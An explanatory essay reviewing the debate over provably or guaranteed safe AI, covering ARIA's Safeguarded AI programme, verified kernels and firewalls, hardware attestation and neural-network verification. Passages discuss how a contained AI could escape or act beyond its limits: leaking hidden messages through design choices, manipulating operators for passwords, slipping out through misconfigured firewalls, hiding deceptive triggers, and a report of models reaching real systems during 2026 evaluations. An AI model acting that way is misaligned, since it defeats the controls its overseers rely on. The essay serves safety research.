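Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But they answer "No" to the title question of *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the book's online supplement.

They think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that some superintelligence will be good, because the proof would rely on a description of the world that may be wrong. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that alters a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of its chips. They add that even if people could meet such a standard, doing so probably wouldn't be worthwhile, because society is right to take justified risks.

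A demand for proof makes sense when a system is probably safe and someone wants to eliminate the remaining doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that researchers are nowhere near that position, and they compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where seatbelts wouldn't help. They agree with Tegmark and Omohundro that uncontrolled superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, but they conclude that people need to stop developing superintelligence, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro call for proofs.

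Their objection in principle doesn't apply to the conditional proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which allow for an estimate of how likely the model is to hold. Whether that estimate could ever be good enough for a superintelligence depends on evidence, not logic.

### Zero risk and bounded risk

Dickson wrote that advocates of GSAI mostly believe in proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero. A commenter objected that this misdescribes the GSAI paper, in which the specification can include probabilities and the verifier is meant to bound the chance of failure. Ammann makes the same complaint and says GSAI doesn't promise "100% safety."

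Dickson doubted that a looser, probabilistic guarantee would be useful. He noted that Tegmark and Omohundro hardly mention probability. He also argued that the threats people care about require something very close to certainty, because adversaries will exploit any weakness and a single failure could be catastrophic. For example, he considered a DNA synthesizer that makes a bioweapon 1 percent of the time to be inadequate. Finally, he suspected that a guarantee with 50 percent confidence would need almost as detailed a simulation of the world as one with nearly 100 percent. He invited readers to give an example of a looser guarantee that would still be worth having.

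The commenter is right about the GSAI paper, but Dickson is right that a loose bound on the risk from each use of a machine is worth very little, because the risk accumulates, as it did over the tank's 1,000 hours. If a synthesizer has an independent 1 percent chance of making a pathogen with each order, the chance of at least one pathogen in 100 orders is about 63 percent. Keeping the total risk to 1 percent over a million orders would require a risk per order of about one in 100 million.

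However, "1 percent" can also mean the chance that an assumption behind the proof is wrong. Suppose that a synthesizer provably refuses every dangerous order as long as the model of its hardware is correct, and that the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. After a million orders, the chance of a pathogen is still at most 1 percent, because the doubt is about a single fact that doesn't change between orders. Even with a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong, this would be far better than today's synthesizers, many of which, according to Omohundro, will make anything for anyone. It looks like the kind of example Dickson asked for, though he could fairly reply that the 10 percent is somebody's estimate and doesn't come from a proof.

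Adversaries complicate this. Omohundro himself points out that an ordinary probability is enough only for uncertain events that an adversary can't influence. Rainfall records can support the claim that a storm will exceed the tank's assumed inflow only once in a million hours, but they don't help against a saboteur who controls a dam upstream. One reader of Dickson's essay was confident they could design a bridge that follows every modern design rule and still falls down. A guarantee against an adversary therefore has to cover the worst thing the adversary can do, and can use probabilities only for events the adversary can't influence. Dickson's demand for near-certainty is reasonable for the events the adversary can influence.

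Dickson's suspicion that weak guarantees are about as hard as strong ones is less convincing as a general rule. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, a synthesizer that refuses any order without a valid digital signature could have an extremely small chance of accepting a forgery, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. But his doubts about modeling still apply when someone has to decide whether a new sequence should be signed.

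Part of this dispute is about the word "guaranteed." Hatfield-Dodds thinks that monitoring a deployed system for anomalies is an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. This objection doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, since the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But people outside the field will probably take "guaranteed" to mean an unconditional promise. Even some people who work on GSAI think the name is wrong and prefer the image of Swiss cheese, in which several imperfect layers of defense cover one another's holes. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), a post sympathetic to verification, describes the same limit as Dickson does, which is that proofs can assure us that a program meets its specification but not that the specification matches the world.

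### Feasible in closed domains, important in open ones

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds says he is frustrated that advocates of GSAI restrict it to closed, well-understood domains, which exclude natural language, when they argue that it is feasible. Yet they argue that it is important because the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, most of which works in open domains. He concedes that the two claims often come from different people.

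A proposal is worth funding for a given purpose only if it is both feasible and important for that purpose. If the arguments for feasibility and importance always came from different advocates, no individual would be inconsistent, but the case for guaranteed safe AI (GSAI) would still have a gap. It is therefore worth checking whether individual advocates argue that the same proposal is both feasible and important for the same purpose.

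Ammann says that GSAI is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. In her argument, the feasible uses are also the important ones, because securing critical infrastructure would itself limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could cause.

But she also says that GSAI is meant for AI so capable that people can't safely interact with it, partly because it might exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who had done doctoral work on automatically generating programs, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The commenter added that if such AI is to be used only where its answers can be formally verified, Ammann should estimate how much economically valuable work that covers.

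Her post partly answers this complaint. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. It could then only hand over the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information and leaves little room for hidden messages. Where requiring a unique solution is too strict, she would limit how much information the choice of solution can carry. For example, an AI that picks one of 1,024 acceptable designs conveys up to 10 bits. A third commenter inferred that people would need to limit the total number of bits they ever receive from the system, and that nobody knows what a safe limit is. Engineering problems usually have many acceptable solutions, so this restriction could exclude much of the research that makes powerful AI attractive, and the complaint therefore has some force against this part of Ammann's case.

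This objection has more force against Omohundro. He and Goldhaber open their project list with forecasts of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029. When a commenter asked whether anyone could formalize social systems and human values in time, Omohundro suggested formalizing mechanisms such as prediction markets and voting rules, so that people could be sure future institutions implement them. The commenter replied that this was "a much lower level of ambition," which made it more feasible, but that it did nothing about AI-designed bioweapons and so couldn't replace a pause in AI development.

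Omohundro answered that only the initial stage is unambitious, and that it must come first because nothing more advanced will work without provably secure hardware and software. In the long run, he said, it appears possible to put absolute limits on the world's computing power, on AI agency and on uncontrolled self-improvement. His evidence for feasibility concerns the initial stage, but much of the proposal's importance comes from those long-run limits, and he gives little argument that the first stage leads to them. This gap doesn't affect his narrower claim that today's voting, banking and communication systems need protection from AI-powered attacks, because he thinks people can verify those systems.

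Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* demonstrates feasibility with AI that writes small verified programs and a project to verify the messaging app Signal, but it argues for the importance of proofs from the need to control superintelligence. He links the two with a conjecture that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a growing share of what they know into ordinary code. If that is true, success with verified code could eventually extend to much of what a superintelligence can do. However, the success of small verified programs is not strong evidence for the conjecture.

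### A bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds calls GSAI "vaporware" and says that a working demonstration would persuade him more than further papers. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would succeed in making one. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not predicting that they would. A co-author of the GSAI paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

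A lock is a fair test of the skeptics' claims. It is a physical object that an intelligent adversary may try to defeat, so a proof about it needs a world model that is accurate about anything an attacker could exploit. But a lock is small, and the proof doesn't require a model of the human body.

Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, with a proof that covers mechanical picking, and someone has built at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the lock exists, experts who have seen the design in advance get until the end of 2027 to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds, and the co-author wins if a credible attempt fails. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone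 built the lock, each of them gives half of his stake to charity.

Other readers immediately asked whether "pick" would include using a custom device that does something mechanically surprising, or an electronic key that senses the pins and adjusts its shape. One reader replied that defining the term is a large part of the difficulty, so the two sides shouldn't try to settle it before betting. Omohundro thinks a good design would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, because lockpickers exploit the way ordinary locks do both in one place. The commenter who had questioned his ambition was skeptical about definitions in general. This commenter recalled that cryptographers took decades to define concepts much simpler than safety from AI, and that they still discover that a published proof or security definition was wrong.

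At these stakes, and ignoring a neutral result, the co-author needs about a 9 percent chance of winning to break even. He later reported that his estimate had fallen below 10 percent. He had expected at least one project combining physical design and software verification to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. The first deadline, at the end of December 2026, has not yet passed.

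If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, that will be only weak evidence that the lock is impossible. He offered to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt, but the agreed terms contain no such condition. A verified lock that an expert then opened would be much better evidence for the skeptics, since it would show that a valid proof was not enough to protect a real object.

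## The case for proving things about software and hardware around the AI

One reader of Dickson's essay asked Omohundro whether anyone could formally prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. Omohundro answered, "I'm focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." This is a third position, in which proofs would cover the systems an AI could attack or run on, but not the AI itself. It differs from both the demand for provably safe AI and the view that proofs won't help.

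Omohundro listed what this would take: software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals to an attacker's sensors, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. An August 2024 newsletter about GSAI went further, almost endorsing the view that GSAI "isn't about AI at all" but about systems written by extremely powerful developers, who happen to be AIs. On that view, what matters is whether people's ability to secure systems grows about as fast as AI's other capabilities.

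### Proving the target secure

The best argument for this position came from a reader criticizing Omohundro's bolder claims. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, which are bugs that let input spill into memory it shouldn't reach. The programmer could also prove that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The reader thought that, with extensions of current techniques, a programmer could even prove that the program does everything it is supposed to do.

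Now suppose the programmer has to prove the program will never harm any other computer. An old database server somewhere on the internet may have an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary-looking requests would trigger. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that server and every other machine the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

An attack on a database can be stopped by proving either that the database is secure or that the attacker is harmless. The first proof is much easier because it needs a specification of only one program, which the database's developers are in a good position to write. The second needs a description of everything the attacker could damage. Proving an AI harmless is hard for the same reason, so it makes sense to start with the database.

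Ammann adds that bug-finding AI helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas formally verified software could let defenders leave the cat-and-mouse game altogether. "Altogether" is too strong, given what happened to the unproved parts of lean-zip, but a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of bug does mean attackers can't exploit that kind.

She recommends domains, such as electrical grids, that people have a solid scientific understanding of and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. She rules out chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what a safe reply is. Human behavior is not an obstacle where it averages out over large numbers of people. For example, a grid operator can calculate an upper limit on a city's demand for electricity without predicting when any one household will boil a kettle. Software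 meets her criterion best because people wrote the rules it follows.

### seL4, a helicopter and a division circuit

An operating system's kernel controls which parts of memory and which devices each program can use. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to be as small as possible. Its proof establishes that the kernel's code behaves as the specification requires. The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as modeled and doesn't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel.

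A proof about such a small piece of software can protect a larger system, because the kernel keeps the other programs apart. Suppose the water tank's computer runs a neural network that proposes valve settings, a verifier that checks them, and a web page that displays the water level. If the kernel isolates the three correctly, an intruder who takes over the web page can't alter the verifier, even though nobody has proved anything about the web page.

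DARPA, the US defense research agency, tried out verified components on vehicles in a project called HACMS. Ammann directs a British research programme and reports in its 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that these components, including seL4, withstood sustained red-teaming (attacks made on the owner's behalf to find weaknesses) on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

These attacks tested something that the proofs could not. If a proof is valid, no attack within its scope can succeed while its premises hold, so a red team can get in only through a false premise or an unproved part. The red teams' failure is therefore evidence that the premises were good enough against attackers of their skill. It is weaker evidence about a more capable attacker. Ammann went too far in her reply to critics when she wrote that the project had shown it feasible to eliminate "all exploitable bugs." ARIA's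 *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) makes the more defensible claim that HACMS produced "meaningfully secure" software. (ARIA is the UK government agency that funds Ammann's programme. It isn't a neutral judge of HACMS, since Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, is now its chief executive.)

Ammann describes the work on seL4 and HACMS as highly labor-intensive, with little scope for automation, and she notes in her 2026 plan that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system. This is a serious limitation for those who want proofs about systems as large as power grids and telephone networks, and it is the main reason they want AI to write the proofs.

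Chip designers have run into a similar limit. Another reader of Dickson's essay described a 2023 paper in which researchers verified a circuit for dividing numbers. They split the problem into parts, and the computer still needed seven and a half hours. The reader also cited Intel, which uses formal verification on smaller parts of a design and simulation for the whole. Someone else replied that seven and a half hours is not long for a proof that engineers need only once, particularly if later proofs can take the result as given. This is a good reply if the parts interact in simple ways. If the interactions are complicated, engineers also have to prove things about them, and the number of possible states grows fastest there.

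Rowhammer is a hardware flaw that can violate the assumptions of a proof about code. When a program reads certain memory cells over and over, bits in neighboring cells can flip, and a proof about the kernel assumes that this doesn't happen. Omohundro proposes that engineers build a formal model of the chip's electrical behavior and identify every pattern of memory access that causes flips. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. An attacker has no reason to run the rewritten version of his own program, so the remedy works only on a machine that runs only programs with such a proof. Protecting the kernel this way therefore requires Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware.

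### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme started with the more ambitious version of GSAI and has since moved toward infrastructure. Its first director, Dalrymple, planned in his original thesis from early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped that success would build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check what the AI proposed before it took effect.

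ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning for this. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and it looked for users in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had canceled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to the tools for modeling and proof.

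He also proposed a new demonstration, a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall at each end could protect such a connection without anyone having to verify the old equipment behind it. Dalrymple said he chose applications like this one because AI was likely to change society sooner than he had assumed, so the programme needed results sooner, and because engineers get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical industries.

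Later the agency also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects continued. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of the chains. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general chat service. This made sense while it seemed possible that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false.

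The programme's second thesis, which Ammann wrote in May 2026, gives as reasons for the change that AI had progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The new goal is "societal resilience", with cybersecurity as the initial focus. This goal suits a world without such an agreement because a gatekeeper protects the public only if every company with dangerous AI uses one, whereas a water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no other company does.

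A first call for cybersecurity proposals, with some teams to build verified components and others to attack them, closed on 1 July 2026. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA now accepts new applications on a rolling basis. Teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a central red-teaming partner will test each system they verify. ARIA has not yet announced who won funding in the first round, so this part of the programme has no results to judge.

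The call requires clearly stated threat models and assumptions alongside the machine-checked proofs. This partly addresses Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, since he wanted people to do threat modeling directly, and here a proof is useless until they have done it.

ARIA's current priorities fit Dickson's prediction that useful results in the near term would look much like existing verification, which mostly means proofs about code. A skeptic could see them as a retreat to what was always feasible. But ARIA is still pursuing the harder goal. It funds work on the theory of modeling physical systems, and Ammann's thesis includes grids, transport and medical devices as targets for when the tools mature.

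### Why Dalrymple changed course

Dalrymple stepped down as director in 2026 and became a technical advisor to the programme. His own work is now about whether AI systems can become wise enough to deserve trust. He led the GSAI paper, so this looks like a loss of faith in formal methods, but he gave a different explanation in an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the original plan was technically feasible, Dalrymple said that it was, and that he had meant it was politically infeasible. He said everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe method for using AI and that governments would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it. He no longer believes governments will do this. He cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a large Chinese effort to end the country's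 dependence on ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. He argues that even a credible chance of success gives China's leaders reason not to agree to a slowdown. He adds that companies and governments see the danger as smaller than they once did, so some would rather race than have everyone slow down.

He also now thinks the method would come too late, because it would need to be ready already to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. In 2022 he expected the work to take 5 to 10 years, which would mean finishing between 2027 and 2032, and another researcher thought that estimate far too optimistic. He says that the modeling work is on schedule, with useful tools due at the end of 2027, but that most of what exists is theory.

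Dalrymple's "too late" objection is a doubt about tractability, because a method that works in 2030 can't protect anyone in 2027. But Dalrymple thinks that people could build the models if the world waited, while Dickson thinks that nobody can build them in the foreseeable future.

He has also changed his view of what proofs are for. He now expects many AI systems to be well-intentioned and some to go rogue. Proofs would help the well-intentioned ones cooperate, since one AI could accept software from another without trusting its author. Proofs about the software wouldn't show which AIs are well-intentioned, so his plan depends on there being many that are and on someone being able to recognize them.

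He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 percent. He bases this partly on research suggesting that good and bad traits in language models tend to occur together, so that training a model to be good in one way makes it better in others. He also relies on his own long conversations with models, but concedes that he can't transfer this evidence to anyone else. The interview therefore gives people who don't share his optimism little reason to adopt it. His argument about coordination, which matters to any plan that needs universal adoption, doesn't depend on that optimism.

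### Attacks that avoid the protected systems

The reader who had asked about the human brain thought that protecting infrastructure would be a partial solution at best, because an AI could act outside it. The AI might set up equipment in a hidden place, underground or even off the planet, and use self-replicating machines to make whatever it needed. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI could be a huge problem. He wanted every AI to run eventually on a single proven infrastructure. Until then, he suggested networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, so that rival countries might tolerate them on their territory. He admitted that he doesn't yet understand how this would happen.

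Both remedies need the kind of international agreement that Dalrymple has given up on. Without that agreement, proofs about infrastructure can limit what a hostile AI does to the systems they cover, but they can't stop the AI from existing or from building systems of its own.

An AI can also get around proven security by manipulating people. A power station's login system might come with a proof that nobody gets in without the right password. If an AI persuades an operator to reveal the password, it gets in even though the proof is still valid. Omohundro's goals include resistance to manipulation, but this is the hardest of them to specify, for the same reason that Ammann excludes chatbots.

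Labenz accepts that Amazon can prove that one customer's software won't break out of its container and affect another's, but he struggles to see how a growing number of such narrow guarantees adds up to safety for society as a whole. Dalrymple answered that the main danger from rogue AI at present is cyberattack, which he considers fundamentally defensible in a way that other attacks are not. Biological attacks are harder to stop, he said, but physical barriers work against them too. He imagines a factory, run by a superintelligent AI, that makes factories for protective masks. People would have to prove that the robots make only masks, and therefore aren't making drones, but they wouldn't have to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless.

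This is a clever way to avoid modeling biology, but it makes the proof depend on the physical world as well as on software. Even if the robots' code is perfect, someone could feed them different materials or attach a different tool. The guarantee also covers only what the factory won't do. Getting the masks to people in time still depends on ordinary logistics.

Dalrymple thinks containing the AI is the easy part. He expects a well-designed container to hold even a superintelligence for another 20 or 30 years, after which new physics might become a concern. Leading companies can't yet achieve the highest security level defined by the research organization RAND, but he thinks they will in a few years because they also need to keep out foreign spies.

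A good design doesn't help if people set it up wrongly, and in 2026 several AI models reached the systems of real organizations during evaluations that people had misconfigured. A proof about the code usually wouldn't have covered such a mistake. For example, a theorem about a firewall might be that it enforces whatever rules the administrator gives it. If those rules allow all outgoing traffic, the firewall lets the AI out and the theorem is still true. Engineers could also prove that the particular rules in use block every route to the internet, and for a simple firewall that might be easy. But they would have to repeat the proof after every change to the rules, and the network diagram they used would have to include any recently added cables.

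### Competition and loops

Hatfield-Dodds predicts that people will keep using machine learning for what it does best. This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with proven code, but it hardly applies to a verified firewall, because a power company can install one and keep its language model.

The firewall has to compete with cheaper firewalls that have no proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says formal verification has been a fringe pursuit for decades, but he expects AI to bring it into the mainstream. Omohundro thinks society will probably keep its insecure grid controllers, telephone systems and voting machines until some big event forces a change. The event may have to be very big, since by his account the faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 caused more than $10 billion in damage, and most software still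 comes without a proof. Another reader was more hopeful, pointing out that companies already pay for secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that guard secrets, even though these have no proof of security. The reader also thought a working example would do more for adoption than a list of design principles.

The objection is much stronger when the AI itself has to work inside the protection. Dalrymple would treat an unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", keeping it in a sealed vessel and taking out only work that comes with a proof. Like Ammann, he would give the AI only problems with a single correct solution. The specification for a mask would start with cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was left and the AI couldn't engrave a hidden message in it.

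Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP, but a company that followed his rule would give up AI for nearly everything else its competitors use it for. He acknowledges that the restriction is severe. It helps explain why his original plan needed an agreement that bound everyone.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection about running a tool in a loop does not apply to a verified firewall, because the firewall's theorem covers every sequence of messages, whether they come from a person, a tool or a tool in a loop.

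For a contained AI, the strength of the objection depends on what the proofs are about. The tank's controller runs in a loop, and the proof allows for this because any permitted command leaves the water at 9 m or lower, so the next round also starts from a safe level. Proofs about separate answers don't ensure that the answers are safe in combination. An AI could supply a provably correct design for a pump one day and for a pressure vessel the next, and someone who asked the right series of questions could end up with the parts of a weapon, even though each design met its own specification. Requiring a unique solution wouldn't prevent this, because it removes only the AI's choice of answer and the user still chooses the questions. Dalrymple would allow only tasks in which people can reliably audit what counts as a hazard. To deal with loops, those people would have to look at the whole series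 of requests, not just the latest one.

### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's last limitation was that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine that was delivered. A vendor could supply a controller for the tank with a valid proof, but the controller's circuit board could have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. An inspector might need the full design and permission to take the machine apart to find out, and giving out that much access creates new security risks. Dickson saw no way to do this check for a service that people use over the internet.

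Ammann's answer is to combine the proof with cryptographic authentication. A standard way of doing this works as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the proof together with a digital fingerprint of the exact program it is about. Changing even one character of the program would change the fingerprint.
2. When the machine starts, a secure chip inside it computes the fingerprint of the program that is about to run, and signs the result with a secret key.
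3. The buyer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

If they match, a chip with that key has reported that it loaded the program in the proof. The buyer can check this from another continent, so Dickson was too pessimistic about remote software. For a chatbot, the check could confirm which model is replying, but it would be of limited use without a proof about the model's replies.

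The buyer still has to trust the chip. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a false report, so Omohundro wants tamper sensors that erase the key when someone opens the device. These sensors can protect a chip after it leaves the factory, but they can't reveal a backdoor the factory put there. Ammann accepts that the hardware needs its own protection against tampering. In her 2026 thesis, she still lists the whole problem among the open challenges and calls for further work on confidential computing, supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the private information behind it.

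Authentication also covers only the electronics. The chip can confirm that the controller is running the right code, but not that its wires lead to the right valve or that the tank has no second pipe. As Dickson said, somebody has to check those in person.

How much this matters depends on who is relying on the proof. A water company that buys a controller already trusts its chip supplier in many other ways, and a signed fingerprint plus an occasional visit to the tank would be a real improvement on what it has now. Ammann also hopes that proofs will help rivals keep agreements, for example by showing that a data center stayed below an agreed limit on the computation used to train a model. In that case, one government might have to trust a chip that the other's companies designed or made, and it would probably insist on taking some of the chips apart.

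## Whether anything useful can be proved about a trained network

Proofs about firewalls and kernels do not establish what the AI itself will do. But a trained network is a mathematical function, and its developer has all its parameters, so people can also try to prove theorems about the network directly. Computer scientists have built programs called network verifiers to do this, and have compared them in an annual competition since 2020.

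### Bounding and splitting

A network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove that the claim holds for every allowed input. It first computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. If the ranges are too wide to settle the claim, it splits the problem into cases and computes narrower ranges for each.

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with two of them:

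$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The output $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier that works with simple ranges calculates that each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2 for $y$. This bound is correct but loose, because both neurons could output 1 together only if $x$ were both 1 and −1.

The loose range is a sound overapproximation of the network's behavior, just as the cautious inflow assumption for the water tank is one of the weather. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general method, which is to replace each operation in the network with one that acts on a whole set of values and to ensure that the resulting set contains every true output. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid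 mistakes" when the sets are much too large, but that they work well in practice.

If the claim is that $y$ stays below 3, the loose bound already proves it. If the claim is that $y$ stays below 1.5, the bound settles nothing, so the verifier splits at $x = 0$:

- If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs $x$, so $y = x \le 1$.
- If $x \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so $y = -x \le 1$.

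Both cases give a maximum of 1, which is exact.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. The verifier can bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. For $x$ between −1 and 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

When the verifier adds these, the $x$ cancels, leaving $y \le 1$. Unlike the fixed ranges, the lines preserve the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$.

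In a larger network, even the linear bounds are imprecise, and more splits are needed. Every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split, so $n$ such neurons can produce $2^n$ cases. The networks in one standard benchmark, which compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each, so the maximum is about $10^{90}$ cases. Good bounds settle most cases many at a time, but when researchers first tried these problems, some took days and others never finished.

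Researchers don't expect to find a verification method that is fast on every network, because Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Such a method would also be fast on thousands of other problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. For example, one of the competition's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and some combination of inputs produces a particular output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the network never produces that output is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

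This is a milder obstacle than the halting problem, since enough computing time always settles the question, and many particular networks are easy to check. But it affects how people build verifiers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that leading verifiers usually give up completeness in order to handle large networks. Any claim they report as proved is true, but sometimes they can't reach an answer.

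### From 100 parameters to 138 million

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 verifiers and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It proved 1,982 of the claims and found counterexamples to another 1,182, which left about 6 percent unsettled. These figures aren't a success rate for networks in general, because competitors propose many of the problems, and the winning team proposed at least seven of the 24 sets.

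The smallest networks encode logic puzzles and have as few as 100 parameters. Another, with 275 parameters, keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the claims about it let only a single pixel vary. The transformers, which have the same basic design as today's language models, have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they label only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. For them, the task is to prove that the label stays the same if every color value in the image changes by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

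Transformers are harder to verify because of attention, the mechanism that decides how much each part of the input influences the others. As *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains, attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies a function called softmax to turn scores into weights. Both operations are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) improve the bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* and verify many cases that earlier methods could not. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to fit all their matrices on one graphics processor, and they adapt methods from large-scale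 training to spread the work over several.

The most ambitious attempt to prove something about a real language model is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026). They tried to show that the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers that encode the prompt change slightly. They succeeded in 20 of 50 cases, and in 45 when they compared the top token with only its 19 closest rivals instead of the full vocabulary. These results fall a little short of proof because part of the calculation uses an error estimate from random samples, multiplied by a safety factor of two, though a search for violations found none. With a model about three times as large, answering a question about a single layer took about 45 minutes per sample. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*,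 Tegmark estimates that a large language model has roughly a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small.

Engineers can make the task easier by training a network to be verifiable, much as Omohundro advises for ordinary software. Training it this way reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier, which labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly. For 66.0 percent of the images, a verifier can prove that the label stays the same under changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labels only 57.2 percent of images correctly and can be verified on 35.5 percent.

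There is also a question of how far to trust a verifier's answer. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Most tools just report that a claim holds, and the organizers describe it as a longer-term goal to make them output a proof that a separate program can check. Until they do, the argument that an untrusted AI could safely supply the proof doesn't apply here, because it relies on a small, trustworthy checker. (The makers of the tool in second place wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.)

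In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the more basic objection that anyone who treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers will reach irrelevant conclusions. The competition partly supports him, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and the organizers had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding decides whether they count. But "irrelevant" is too strong, because rounding matters mainly for claims that hold by a tiny margin, and at least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

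### What these properties are worth

Most of the claims about image classifiers and language models concern robustness, meaning that a small change to the input doesn't change the output. A robust model isn't necessarily honest or harmless, since a chatbot that told the same lie however a user phrased the question would also be robust.

The best argument for proofs was that they cover every input, including those on which a deceptive system would stop pretending. But a robustness proof covers only inputs close to one that somebody chose, so it misses a hidden trigger that lies further away, just as an ordinary test would.

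For text, the region a proof covers can contain no prompt except the original. Zhang and colleagues shifted the encoded prompt by only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another, and no other prompt lies that close. They also tried a much wider region that spans five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a user would care about, but there they certified only how attention behaves in the first layer of a very small model.

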